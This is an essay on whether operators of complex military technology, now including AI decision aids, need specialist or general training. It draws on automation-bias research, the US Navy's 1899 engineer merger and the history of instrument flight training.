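# Specialist expertise or general user literacy for operators of complex military technology

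## What an operator can know, and when that knowledge helps

When an armed force adopts a complex machine, it has to decide who will understand it. One option is a specialist cadre, a selected group who receive long, dedicated training and are the only people allowed to operate or supervise the system. Another is general user literacy, where everyone who uses the system learns what it does, how to use it and where it fails. Navies faced this choice with steam engines in the nineteenth century. Armed forces faced it again with aircraft, nuclear reactors, automated air defence, computerised ship controls and drones, and now face it with artificial intelligence (AI).

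The choice between specialist expertise and general user literacy affects error as well as money and manpower. Some military systems run by themselves while a person monitors them and intervenes when needed, an arrangement called supervisory control. Others are decision aids, which recommend an answer or action that a person may accept or reject. In both cases, the person is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes but may miss them or add new ones. Whether training reduces these errors depends on what it teaches.

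### Four kinds of knowledge

An operator could know four things about a decision aid that labels each vehicle in a drone's video as military or civilian.

The most basic kind of knowledge is procedural: how to select a vehicle, read the label, accept or reject it, and restart the software when it freezes. The second kind is a working understanding of what the system does with its inputs. An operator might know, for example, that the software compares a vehicle's shape and heat with examples from its training, and does not use information about who has been using that road all week. The third kind covers limits and signs of failure, for instance that snow and camouflage netting make the labels worse, or that a label that flips from frame to frame may be wrong. The fourth kind is the theory behind the design, such as how training adjusts the software and why a displayed confidence of 95% does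 not necessarily mean that the label is right 95% of the time.

Lee and See give a related classification in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on why people rely on machines. People base their trust on a machine's performance (what it does, and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). The list doesn't include procedures, which a person can follow by rote without any view on whether the machine deserves trust.

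Different jobs require different mixtures of knowledge. A maintainer needs a working picture of the aid that goes down to its parts. A commander deciding whether to use the aid on a given day needs to know its limits but not the keystrokes. The designer needs the theory, but may know less than anyone else about field conditions such as snow. The dispute is over how much the operator needs to know beyond procedures.

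The division between these jobs also varies. The US Army used to train separate groups of soldiers to fly and repair its tactical drones. It is now merging the two jobs, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), because one soldier can both operate and maintain most small drones, whereas larger aircraft such as the retired RQ-7B Shadow required separate specialists. The Army's special operations forces divide the work differently. *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026) describes operators who pilot, deploy and maintain robotic systems, and "integrators" who learn the underlying architecture well enough to take a system apart and rebuild it for a problem that standard equipment cannot solve.

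In a study for the US Navy's research office, *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested whether operators who already have the procedures gain anything from understanding how a device works. Forty people learned ten procedures for a small control panel of switches, buttons and lights. The goal was to make one light flash, sometimes despite a simulated fault. Everyone received the same training in the procedures, but half first studied a diagram that presented the panel as the controls of a spaceship's weapon, with power flowing through a booster into either of two accumulators and on to the gun. The other half learned the steps by rote.

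The people with the diagram learned each procedure 28% faster on average. In tests immediately afterwards and a week later, they carried out a correct procedure 80% of the time, against 67% for the rote group, and they found shortcuts far more often. In a second experiment, two groups of five received no instruction in the procedures. On their first run through the faults, the people with the diagram tried about 9 actions per fault and the others about 23.

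However, learning the diagram took about 1,140 seconds and saved only about 760 seconds across the ten procedures, so it increased total training time. It also failed to help with one fault. When the main accumulator's light was on and the gun still did not fire, the gun itself must have been broken, but most people in both groups switched to the other accumulator anyway, which was pointless.

Kieras and Bovair concluded that useful knowledge of how a device works can be "very superficial and incomplete", provided that the operator can infer the next step from it. Such knowledge is worth learning when a machine is new, when it breaks, or when an operator has forgotten the steps after a long gap. It may add nothing to a simple or well-practised task, which is why people can use a telephone without knowing how the exchange works. A mistaken understanding of the device can make performance worse.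 It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI, because the panel in their study always behaved as its diagram implied, and few AI systems have a diagram that reliable.

### Four ways to staff a machine

A closed cadre of specialists, like the one that runs the US Navy's nuclear reactors, develops the deepest expertise. But its members need long training before they are useful, and the force cannot quickly enlarge this small pool or easily spare people from it for other work. The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that complex skills compete for the same person's time. The Army created a separate specialty of robotics technician in October 2026, starting with ten warrant officers. *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026) reports a senior warrant officer's explanation that special forces teams could not absorb the work because it could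 not be "an additional task or an additional hat".

The main alternative for officers is to train generalists who must qualify on each system before operating it. A generalist officer rotates through many duties and learns to command the whole unit rather than master one machine. Qualification usually requires an examination and a period of supervised practice. This gives the force people it can reassign and commanders who have done the work themselves. But each new system takes up more of the limited training time, and skill fades once the officer moves on. If Kieras and Bovair are right about forgotten steps, understanding how a system works is more useful to a rotating generalist than to a specialist who drills the same procedures every day.

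Setting a qualification also requires somebody to decide what a user must understand. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recommend such standards in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* after looking at civilian driving, where a software update can give a car new automated features and the driver gets written notes but no test.

Another option is to give everyone baseline training. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a version of this for AI, in a political declaration that urges states to train the personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI in what those systems can and cannot do. Baseline training takes little time per person and gives everyone some knowledge to use when the expert is away, but the total time may be large. One day of instruction for 100,000 people takes 100,000 working days, more than the 90,000 needed for an 18-week course for 1,000 specialists. Such limited instruction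 also carries its own risk. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite behavioural research in which people who knew nothing about a technology tended to fear and reject it, while a little familiarity could make them overconfident in it.

A tiered system combines these arrangements, and the US Army's approach to robots and AI in 2026 looks most like one. The Army trains about 30 drone specialists a week (Nieberg, 2026, *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*). The special operations integrators take an 18-week course. Leaders from first lieutenant to major, and from sergeant first class upwards, have a three-week pilot course (U.S. Army, *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*). The Army has also opened a career field for AI officers, who are intended to be a "core group of uniformed experts" (U.S. Army, *Army establishes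 new AI, machine learning career path for officers*).

Tiered training spares most people the long course, but the force has to keep several curricula current. It also creates a new risk, because an operator may not recognise that a problem is beyond them, or may not reach someone who can solve it in time.

### Following and rejecting advice

People can rely on an automated system too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on the system more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission, when a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned and whose crew did not intervene as the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that is better than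 one's own judgment. For example, some paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, sorted the answers in an aircraft-identification experiment into four boxes:

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
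| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias (error of commission) | Correct rejection |

The table has no box for errors of omission, unless an alarm's silence counts as advice that all is well. Its labels are also harsher than the definitions. Someone who sensibly follows a very good aid will sometimes make a mistake by following it. A single such mistake does not prove bias, because bias and aversion are tendencies that are visible only over many cases.

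Reducing one of these errors does not necessarily reduce the other. The West Point cadets in that experiment followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, but rejected right advice about as often as the civilians did.

The goal is trust calibration, which means that a person relies on a system to the degree that it is reliable in the specific situation. Lee and See use "calibration" more narrowly, for whether the level of trust fits the machine's capability, and "resolution" for how finely trust tracks changes in that capability. An operator who gives every label from a 90%-accurate aid exactly 90% trust is well calibrated on average but doesn't know which labels are wrong.

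### One hundred cases

Suppose the vehicle aid labels 100 vehicles and gets 90 right. There are only two possible labels, so rejecting one corrects it if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right. An operator who accepts every label gets 90 right.

An operator who catches half of the aid's ten errors adds 5 to the score. If the same operator also rejects 5% of the 90 correct labels, 4.5 correct answers are lost, and the score is 90 + 5 − 4.5 = 90.5. If the operator rejects 10% of them, the loss is 9 and the score drops to 86, below the 90 that a person would get by accepting every label without looking at the video.

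The break-even point is where gains and losses cancel. With *r* as the share of correct labels that the operator rejects, 90*r* = 5, so *r* is about 5.6%. More generally, if the aid is right with probability *p* and the operator catches a share *c* of its errors, the operator improves on the aid only when

*r* < *c*(1 − *p*) / *p*.

The more accurate an aid is, the smaller the share of its right answers an operator can reject before overriding it does more harm than good. For an operator who catches half the errors, this break-even rate is 16.7% with an aid that is 75% accurate, but only about 0.5% with one that is 99% accurate. These figures assume that all errors are equally bad, which is seldom true in war. If each mistake the operator catches would have done five times the harm of a wrongly rejected label, the break-even rate for the 90% aid rises from 5.6% to about 28%.

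If an aid labels 90 of 100 cases correctly, an operator who rejects ten of its labels at random will, on average, throw away 9 right answers and fix 1 wrong one, for a score of 82. Following the aid more often would raise that score without any gain in understanding. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* makes the same point about AI advice in general. So a course that only makes people more trusting can raise their score no higher than the aid's own 90, while a course that only makes them more suspicious will lower it. To get past 90, the operator has to tell good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accordingly separates the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

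People can fall well below the break-even point. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. They overrode it in 30.5% of cases, correcting an error in 9.7% of all cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 20.8%. As a result, they were right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted every answer. They caught 39% of the system's errors, so they could have rejected up to 13% of its right answers and still broken even, but they rejected 28%.

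Telling participants more about the system did not fix this. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with a written explanation of each. The second group accepted correct advice more often (77% of the time against 68%) but caught fewer errors (35% against 44%). They scored about 67, against 62 for the first group, which is almost exactly what they would have scored by just agreeing with the system more often. Mishra and colleagues suggest this was because the extra information described how the system had reached its answer and added no new evidence about the car.

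Knowledge of limits differs from the rest in this respect. In the example of the 100 vehicles, say that 15 appear in snow, where the aid gets only 8 right, against 82 of the 85 in clear weather, and that the operator can call a ground observer who is right 80% of the time in any weather. An operator who always trusts the observer can expect 80 correct answers, and one who always trusts the aid gets 90. An operator who knows about the snow and turns to the observer only then can expect 94, with 82 from clear weather and 12 from snow. That operator needs no theory of the software and hardly needs a working picture of it, but does need a second source that is more accurate than the aid in snow, and the discipline not to override the aid in clear weather.

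## Engineers and deck officers in the steam navy, 1880 to 1941

Captains of sailing warships understood what made their ships move. They ordered the sails set, aimed the guns largely by turning the ship, and could watch the results from the deck. Steam moved the source of power below decks, and navies brought in engineers to run the engines. In the US Navy, these engineers formed a separate corps of staff officers who, like surgeons and pursers, could not command a ship. Deck officers, known as the line, held command.

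*Convergent Corps*, Kopin's short history of the resulting dispute, explains that American warships commonly cruised under sail to save coal and raised steam for battle. The captain therefore depended on the engineer most when the ship was fighting.

### The quarrel over rank

In 1871 the engineers gained ordinary naval rank, so a senior engineer could outrank the executive officer, the ship's second in command. In January 1878 hundreds of line officers complained to the Secretary of the Navy that staff officers no longer considered themselves subordinate to the executive officer, and that discipline was suffering. According to Kopin, the engineers replied that they claimed authority only over people of lower rank and that everyone aboard still served under the captain. The dispute continued in 1894, when an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute called the staff corps "auxiliaries".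 It described their work as essential but argued that line officers were accountable to the country for it.

Alfred Thayer Mahan, later famous as a naval strategist, was one of the signers of the 1878 letter. *Commanding Men and Machines* (Hagerott, 2008), a history of how the US Navy has prepared its commanders, describes an essay Mahan wrote the following year. He argued that an officer's profession was war and that machines were only a means to it. He thought too much attention to machinery would narrow officers, make them overcautious and lead them "to substitute calculation for judgment". Mahan wanted commanders to study tactics and strategy instead, and he helped to establish the Naval War College in 1884.

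George Melville, who headed the Navy's Bureau of Steam Engineering from the late 1880s until 1903, thought machinery was steadily shrinking the deck officer's role. In 1896 he quoted at length a European writer who held that "everything is engines in the Navy" and that navies gave engineers their due rank only when forced to. His allies added that the officer in a gun turret was already doing an engineer's work because he, like an engineer, directed men and moving machinery inside a steel compartment.

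Mahan and Melville disagreed about whether engineers or deck officers mattered more, but neither wanted to combine the two professions. Mahan warned against blurring the distinction between them, and Melville would have preferred to keep a separate engineering corps with higher standing.

### The merger of 1899

The plan to combine engineers and deck officers came from Ira Hollis, a former naval engineer teaching at Harvard, who published it in the *Atlantic Monthly* in September 1897. Theodore Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, took it up, and by December a board he had convened recommended much the same plan, arguing that every officer on a modern warship "in reality has to be an engineer whether he wants to or not".

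The board did not think this would be hard. Navigators, torpedo officers and electrical experts were already line officers who did a specialised job for a time, and the board saw no reason engineers should be different. Enlisted men would drive the engines, just as they had handled the sails. The board accepted that officers would need more technical training, but denied that this would displace the other qualities of a commander.

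Supporters of combining engineers and deck officers also relied on a historical analogy. English warships had once carried mariners to sail them and soldiers to fight them, until the navy combined the two trades in one officer. Secretary of the Navy John Long argued that the navigator's and engineer's work was now merging in the same way. Hagerott objects that Long and Roosevelt asserted this comparison without analysing it. A young officer in the age of sail could learn both trades by practising them at sea. The analogy therefore held only if engineering was also a practical craft, and in the 1890s American engineers were beginning to replace workshop training with mathematics and science. Congressman Low of New York also objected during the debate that training people in specialties was "the only path that leads to higher attainment".

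Many officers shared these doubts but supported the bill because it promised faster promotion. Officers rose by seniority, and so slowly that speeding up promotion mattered more to them than the merger did. One officer wrote in 1902 that colleagues who considered the merger "utterly Utopian" had still hoped the bill would pass because it would help them advance. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Navy Department, 1897-1911* reports that Roosevelt, who had linked the two issues, left the department in May 1898 to fight in the Spanish-American War.

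The bill became law in March 1899. Its official title described it as a reorganisation to make naval and marine personnel more efficient. Judge Peelle of the US Court of Claims quoted its first section in a 1902 opinion. That section transferred all officers of the Engineer Corps to the line. The Naval Academy would train all future officers for both engineering and deck duty.

Alden, in a letter published by the Naval Submarine League, explains that existing engineers above the rank of commander were assigned only to shore duty. The others had up to two years to pass an examination for full line status, but many retired instead. A 1914 Navy Register, reproduced by ibiblio, still has a footnote for officers who were "to perform engineer duty on shore only", 15 years after the law was meant to make engineers and deck officers the same.

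### Why engineering suffered

The Act did not specify how much engineering an officer had to know, or require any particular officer to pursue it after leaving the academy. Officers who did pursue it took a career risk, because command was still the most prized position. In 1905 the Navy's chief engineer advised officers starting an engineering course to keep up the other duties that led to command. Kopin writes that as late as the First World War, an admiral told Chester Nimitz, who later commanded the Pacific Fleet, to turn from engineering to leading people.

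Contemporaries disagreed about how well the academy was preparing its students. One article, held in the Great Lakes Art Database, described it as essentially a school of engineering whose graduates could fill civilian engineering jobs as well as technical school graduates could. A 1906 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings* reported complaints from the ships about how little midshipmen knew. Engineering, ordnance and electricity needed more time than the timetable gave them, while the expanding fleet needed officers as fast as the academy could produce them.

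American ships became prone to breakdowns, and observers blamed the inexperienced officers who had replaced the veterans of the old corps. In 1904 the head of the engineering bureau called it "alarming" that so few line officers were taking up engineering seriously. The next year a steam explosion killed sailors aboard the USS *Bennington*, and much of the public concluded that the young ensign serving as chief engineer had been unqualified.

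These complaints are weaker evidence against the merger than they seem. Hagerott reports what contemporaries thought about reliability but gives no breakdown rates for the years before and after 1899. Boilers had exploded under the old corps too, and public opinion about an ensign does not establish what caused the *Bennington* explosion.

The Navy was also short of officers of every kind. An article in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes reported that the enlisted force had doubled from 12,000 in a few years, while the number of line officers, excluding the transferred engineers, had not changed in 15 years. Another article in the archive, apparently by a British writer, argued that engineers had been too few even before the merger and blamed the department for failing to train more. An early defender of the law had predicted, in a piece from the same archive, that it would produce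 inefficiency if the people in charge resisted it.

The merger is better evidence about the harm done by abolishing a specialist cadre than about whether every officer could become a competent engineer, because the Navy never made every officer learn engineering. The old engineers retired before the Navy had trained anyone to replace them. The merger also aimed for more than general user literacy, since the new line officer was supposed to be able to take an engineer's place.

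### The specialists return

The Navy first tried to fill the gap with 100 warrant machinists, men promoted for their practical experience. Its leaders soon conceded that machinists could not fully replace highly trained engineers, particularly in designing ships and supervising their construction. Melville proposed a postgraduate course in 1901, and a graduate school of marine engineering opened at Annapolis in 1909. About 200 officers applied for its ten places in 1910. By then, at least, the Navy had more officers willing to study engineering than places to train them.

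The Navy moved back towards specialists in steps. A 1909 order barred officers selected for permanent design work from command at sea. In 1916 Congress went further and created the category of Engineering Duty Only, for line officers who gave up any chance of command to design and build ships and weapons. They kept the title of line officer, so the merger survived in name. *An Act To transfer the active list of the Construction Corps* (1940) abolished the separate corps of naval constructors and moved its officers into the line too, but by then not every line officer could command.

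Britain tried a more thorough version of the same idea. Under the Royal Navy's common-entry scheme of 1902, future deck officers, engineers and marines joined together and shared their first eight or nine years of training, which was meant to make them interchangeable. Hagerott notes that the Royal Navy eventually adopted a more specialised system than the American one, and Kopin writes that it still keeps its engineers in a separate corps with no share in command. A lack of shared training was the obvious defect of the American merger, but it cannot explain why the British scheme failed. The American quarrel shows how much of the resistance to such schemes could be about status, so the British scheme's abandonment does not prove that its graduates were bad engineers.

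### Ernest King's generalists

By the end of the First World War, the line had to absorb two more machines, the airplane and the submarine. US naval aviation had grown from nine officers in 1914 to about 7,000 in 1918, many of them reservists with little loyalty to the regular Navy. Submarines were also becoming more important. By then the Navy had replaced promotion by seniority with selection by boards of officers, so any group attached to one machine could promote its own members if it controlled a board.

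In 1919 the Navy asked three captains, Ernest King, Dudley Knox and William Pye, to redesign the training of line officers. King, who wrote the plan, had grown up around a railway machine shop and served as a chief engineer at sea, and he admired Mahan. He complained that the existing system gave officers four years of instruction at the academy and then none for forty years.

Under King's plan, a new officer spent two years aboard a large surface ship, so that future pilots and submariners began with the same experience as everyone else. The officer could then spend three years in aircraft, submarines, destroyers or other small ships. About seven years into the career, the officer went ashore for a General Line Course, which taught tactics, politics, economics and some engineering. After more time at sea, the officer attended the Naval War College twice, once before taking command and again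 before promotion to admiral.

The result was meant to be a generalist officer who could use ships, submarines and aircraft together. King did not expect this officer to be expert in everything. Each officer would also have a sub-specialty in designing equipment, managing it, or planning and conducting operations. King compared this to trade, in which people produce different goods and exchange them. Officers would share what they knew, and the commander would combine it. This was less demanding than what Roosevelt's board had asked for, since every officer needed a working knowledge of the main machines but only some needed to know any one of them in depth.

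The Navy never made the whole sequence compulsory, but it gave officers a strong reason to follow it. Promotion depended on written examinations, and anyone who completed a War College course, in person or by post, was excused from the strategy and tactics section. In one month of 1929, 520 regular officers, out of roughly 5,000 in the line, were taking the correspondence courses.

The first main argument for the system was that officers who had spent their careers with one machine might favor it over the needs of the fleet. A Navy board made this point in 1948, warning that each new weapon gave prestige to the people skilled in its use and encouraged them to seek autonomy. The second was that breadth helped officers cope with changes in technology. A career could last 40 years, and nobody in 1919 could know which machines an admiral would be commanding in 1945.

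Hagerott, who favours generalists, finds support for King in the careers of the Second World War's admirals. Nimitz was an expert on diesel engines but commanded both surface ships and submarines. William Halsey spent years in surface ships and as a naval attaché, qualified as a pilot late in his career, and then led carrier forces. About half of admirals had attended the War College in 1924, 63% in 1930, and 83 out of 84 by 1941. Of the 13 full admirals at the end of the war, 12 had attended.

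The figures show that the Navy promoted officers with this background, but not that the background made them better commanders. If 83 of 84 admirals had attended the War College, attendance could hardly distinguish the good ones from the rest, and the proportion among the wartime full admirals was a little lower. Some of the rise also had other causes, since Josephus Daniels, Secretary of the Navy from 1913, had already made attendance a condition of promotion for senior officers. The War College taught strategy, so attendance is weak evidence of how well an admiral understood engines or aircraft. Later Navy studies endorsed King's approach, but they were not entirely independent of it, because one of them, the 1944 Pye Report, is named after his co-author.

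A better argument for the system is that the Navy kept its aviators, while the Army's eventually left to form a separate Air Force. Regular naval pilots had all served in surface ships first, but King's training was not the only possible reason they stayed. Aviators could earn up to 50% extra pay, and Congress had reserved command of aircraft carriers for qualified aviators, which gave pilots a route to high command inside the Navy. That rule also limited generalism, since even Halsey, with his broad experience, could not command a carrier until he had qualified to fly.

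King's plan never solved the problem that the 1899 merger had created. Line officers still had to fill many of the old corps' engineering posts while preparing for command. In 1924 A. J. Chantry, a naval constructor who headed the academy's mathematics department, argued that the Navy was already asking more of its line officers than people could manage, and proposed relieving them of design, construction and maintenance. The Navy kept both sets of duties, which officers could manage partly because much of their engineering was still practical. Some of their graduate training took place at a General Electric factory or a weapons proving ground, and even the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did not adopt a fully scientific engineering curriculum until the mid-1930s. A growing number of engineering-only officers also took over some of the hardest work, and the Navy added a similar category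 for aviation. King's generalists relied on specialists from the start, and this arrangement lasted until Admiral Hyman Rickover's nuclear programme overturned it in the 1960s.

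## Pilots, instruments and standard procedures, 1920s to 1960s

A steamship captain could send orders to the engine room, but a pilot has to both command and operate the aircraft. Armed forces therefore put qualified specialists at the controls, and during the Second World War they had to train hundreds of thousands of them. Scholars usually link the US Navy's shift from generalist officers to technical specialists with aviation, and date it to between about 1935 and 1947, but Hagerott traces it to the nuclear programme. Aviation changed what operators had to learn, because pilots had to trust their instruments over their bodily sensations, and later to follow written procedures even when they thought they knew better ones.

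### Why pilots lose control in cloud

In clear air a pilot keeps the wings level by looking at the horizon. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates in *Airman Education Programs* that vision provides up to 90% of a person's sense of orientation. In cloud, the pilot has only the inner ear and the pressure of the seat to go by, and both can mislead.

The inner ear contains three semicircular canals, fluid-filled loops that detect rotation. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind the walls of the canal and bends tiny hairs, which signal a turn to the brain. If the turn continues at a steady rate, the fluid catches up within about 10 to 20 seconds, the hairs straighten and the feeling of turning stops. When the pilot then levels the wings, the fluid keeps moving for a while, which feels like a turn in the opposite direction, and the pilot naturally responds by banking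 back into the original turn. If a turn begins slowly enough, the pilot may never feel it.

The pressure a pilot feels from the seat is also an unreliable guide to whether the aircraft is turning. The physician Mohler (1995) explains that acceleration in a turn feels like gravity. In a smoothly banked turn, the pilot therefore feels pressed straight down into the seat, much as in level flight.

*180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954) describes how pilots fatally lose control of an airplane. A gust or a slight imbalance starts a turn that the pilot doesn't notice. The bank steepens, the nose drops and the airplane speeds up. The pilot notices the speed and pulls back on the controls to raise the nose, but with the wings banked, this tightens the turn. The nose drops further, the speed rises again and the pilot pulls harder. Pilots call this a graveyard spiral. Other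 pilots stare at the altimeter and airspeed indicator, which lag behind the airplane's motion, and react to the late readings with steeper and steeper climbs and dives until the airframe breaks.

Before pilots understood this, some blamed the instruments. According to *Cloud Flying in the First World War* (1966), many British pilots reported early in the war that their compasses pointed in almost any direction in cloud. A pilot who could not see the horizon was likely to turn without knowing it, and turning upsets a magnetic compass. The Earth's field pulls the needle downwards as well as north, so when the airplane banks and the compass tilts with it, the downward pull swings the needle away from north. Keith Lucas, a university scientist who had moved to the aircraft research establishment at Farnborough, tested ordinary compasses in flight and then designed one that let pilots hold a straight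 course in cloud.

Bryan and colleagues found that many amateur pilots in the 1950s still held another mistaken belief, that they could learn instrument flying gradually by going up in slightly worse visibility each time. A pilot with even a very small view of the outside can fly reasonably safely by looking at it, but a pilot with no view has to use a different method and rely on the instruments.

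### Learning to trust the instruments

In the mid-1920s, many people thought nobody would solve the problem of blind flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Blind*. The industrialist Daniel Guggenheim paid for a laboratory to work on it, and the Army lent the laboratory Lieutenant Jimmy Doolittle. On 24 September 1929, Doolittle took off from Mitchel Field in New York, flew a 15-mile course and landed, without leaving the cover of his rear cockpit. A second pilot, Lieutenant Benjamin Kelsey, sat in front in case of trouble. American Heritage's *1929* reports that Kelsey held both hands in the air to show that Doolittle was flying.

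Doolittle followed a radio beacon and used three new instruments: a precise altimeter, a gyroscopic compass, and an artificial horizon, which displayed the airplane's tilt (Transportation History, *An Aviation Legend Makes His Most Pivotal Contribution to Flight Technology*, 2020). The compass and the artificial horizon each relied on a spinning gyroscope, which keeps its direction while the airplane moves around it and so is not subject to the errors of the inner ear or the magnetic compass.

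The flight proved that a pilot could fly from take-off to landing by instruments alone, but not that an ordinary pilot could do so, since Doolittle shared direction of the laboratory and knew the equipment better than almost anyone. The Army was slow to teach its other pilots. In *Duckworth's Legacy*, Glines (1990) recalls finishing flight training in January 1942 with five hours of instrument instruction in the air and eight in a Link trainer, a ground simulator. The training airplanes had an artificial horizon and a directional gyro, but a check pilot told Glines to keep both locked because they were "for airline pilots". Glines later realised that neither the check pilot nor the instructor knew how to use them.

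Cadets learned to fly by "needle, ball, and airspeed": a turn indicator, a ball that showed whether the airplane was slipping sideways, and the airspeed indicator. None of these directly showed whether the wings were level, so the pilot had to work it out. Joseph Duckworth, a former airline pilot with 12,000 hours of experience, replaced this with a "full panel" method while running training at an Army flying school in Mississippi. Students also used two gyroscopic instruments, the magnetic compass, the climb indicator and a clock, and practised timed turns, climbs and descents to specified headings and altitudes.

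To test the new full-panel method, Duckworth asked other schools for the eight cadets who had scored highest with the old method and compared them with the eight weakest full-panel graduates. Instructors from outside the project examined all sixteen. The weakest full-panel cadet scored higher than the best cadet trained with the old method. The sample is small and the account is Duckworth's later recollection, but comparing the strongest of one group with the weakest of the other should have hidden any modest advantage.

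The instruments were already in the cockpit, so the improvement came from teaching people to use them. Students learned the cross-check, in which the pilot looks repeatedly from one instrument to another to see whether they agree. If the pilot feels a left turn but the artificial horizon, the turn indicator and the compass all show straight flight, the pilot ignores the feeling. If the artificial horizon shows level wings while the turn indicator and compass show a turn, the artificial horizon may have failed. Catching such failures matters because, as the FAA's *Spatial Disorientation* warns, an instrument failure in cloud can be as deadly as a lack of training. The pilot needs to trust the instruments enough to override a strong physical sensation but should not trust any single one completely. The Air Force officer Joe Chapa later proposed this combination as a model for AI education.

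Instrument training reduced the danger of disorientation but did not remove it. Air & Space Magazine's *The Disorient Express* cites a US Air Force review of 633 crashes between 1980 and 1989, decades after such training had become routine. Disorientation was a factor in 13% of them, and in 25 to 30% of crashes of high-performance aircraft.

### Mass training and the flying sergeants

Duckworth's method spread because he trained instructors rather than pilots. The Army published his manual within sixty days of calling his team together in January 1943, and in March a school for instrument instructors opened at Bryan, Texas. Instructors came for thirty days, spent a third of their flying time teaching a fellow student, and went home to set up their own courses. Glines credits the school with a much lower rate of weather accidents worldwide but gives no figures.

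The scale of wartime training made this approach necessary. The Army produced only a few hundred pilots a year in the 1930s, but it graduated about 193,000 between July 1939 and August 1945. Roughly 124,000 other trainees failed or died before finishing. Flying accidents in the continental United States killed about 15,000 Army airmen during the war, both students and qualified crew.

The Army coped with these numbers by dividing the work. *Training to Fly* (Cameron 1999), the Air Force's official history, describes how pilots went through primary, basic and advanced schools and then a transition course for bombers, fighters or observation aircraft. Navigators, bombardiers and gunners had their own schools, and crews then trained as units. Every pilot was still a specialist by the standards of the steam navy, but the Army could train large numbers of them because each stage was short and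 each instructor taught only part of the job.

The Army also had to decide who could become a pilot. The argument for restricting flying to officers was that a pilot commands an aircraft and often a crew, which takes education and judgement as well as skill at the controls. For most of the interwar period the Army expected its flying cadets to have two years of college. Supporters of enlisted pilots argued that flying is a skill a school can teach and test, and that there were not enough college men. The Army had trained a few enlisted pilots since 1912, and Britain's Royal Air Force relied heavily on sergeant pilots in 1940.

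In June 1941, Congress allowed the US Army to train enlisted men with a high-school education as pilots. They took the same flying course as the cadets but graduated as sergeants instead of lieutenants. Between 2,500 and 3,000 of these "flying sergeants" qualified before the Army ended the arrangement in 1942 and created a new rank, flight officer, for pilots without a commission. In January 1942, the Army had also replaced the college requirement for cadets with an entrance examination.

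Much of this dispute was about status, as it had been with the Navy's engineers. Sergeants and lieutenants passed the same tests and flew the same aircraft, so pilots of either rank needed the same knowledge. When the Army removed the college requirement, it opened the course to more people but still required them to qualify at the end, so flying remained a specialist skill. The argument returned decades later over who should fly unmanned aircraft.

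Instrument flying remained an extra skill for some time, even among qualified pilots. According to *Six Amazing Years* (Dunn, 2011), a retired admiral's account of naval aviation safety, only specially trained naval aviators could fly on instruments before 1950. The Navy then ordered all naval aviators to hold an instrument rating by the middle of 1952.

### The 178-second experiment

Private pilots were under no such order. A foundation attached to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association asked the University of Illinois for a short course that would help an ordinary pilot caught in cloud to turn around and fly out. Bryan and colleagues began by measuring what untrained pilots could do.

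The researchers recruited twenty volunteers, aged 19 to 60, with no experience of instrument flying. Each flew a Beechcraft Bonanza, a fast single-engine airplane that none of them had ever flown solo. The pilots wore blue goggles behind amber windows, which together blocked the view outside. The researchers also covered the artificial horizon, the directional gyro and the climb indicator. An instructor timed how long each pilot took to reach a dangerous condition, defined as a stall, a bank of more than 45 degrees, a speed above normal fast cruise, or an obvious and prolonged loss of altitude or direction.

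Of the twenty pilots, nineteen entered a graveyard spiral and one pulled the airplane up towards a stall. They took an average of 178 seconds to do so, with a range of 20 to 480 seconds, though seven took 65 seconds or less.

The experiment measured the time until an instructor stepped in, and every pilot survived, but the figure became famous as a survival time. A Government of Canada leaflet, *178 seconds*, presents it as how long an untrained pilot can expect to live in bad weather. AVweb's *Surviving VFR into IMC* traces the phrase "178 seconds to live" to a 1993 FAA magazine article and warns that it might persuade frightened pilots to give up. The researchers also made the test deliberately hard. They chose the Bonanza because their technique was hardest to use in it, loaded the weight as far back as the rules allowed, and hid the instruments that would have helped most. A pilot in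 a steadier airplane with a full panel might last longer, although the experience of Duckworth's cadets suggests that the extra instruments would do little for someone who had never learned to use them.

In the less famous but more useful second half of the study, the pilots took four lessons, each with about 20 minutes of discussion and 40 minutes of flying. Two needed an extra lesson. Each pilot then tried three times to enter simulated cloud, turn around and descend under control, and 59 of the 60 attempts succeeded.

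The technique required very little skill. The pilot first took both hands off the control wheel, so that the airplane's own stability would settle it, and kept the turn indicator centred with the rudder pedals. The pilot then lowered the landing gear, reduced power, set the trim to a marked position, adjusted the propeller and power to another mark, and turned gently with the rudder until the compass showed the return heading. Letting go of the wheel was the hardest step psychologically. When two pilots later held the wheel to try to smooth out the airplane's motion, they made it worse.

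This is strong evidence that a few hours of instruction can give ordinary users a reliable way out of one specific emergency. It doesn't show how long the skill lasts, because the researchers tested it only at the end of the course. An instructor also sat beside every pilot, which removed much of the fear.

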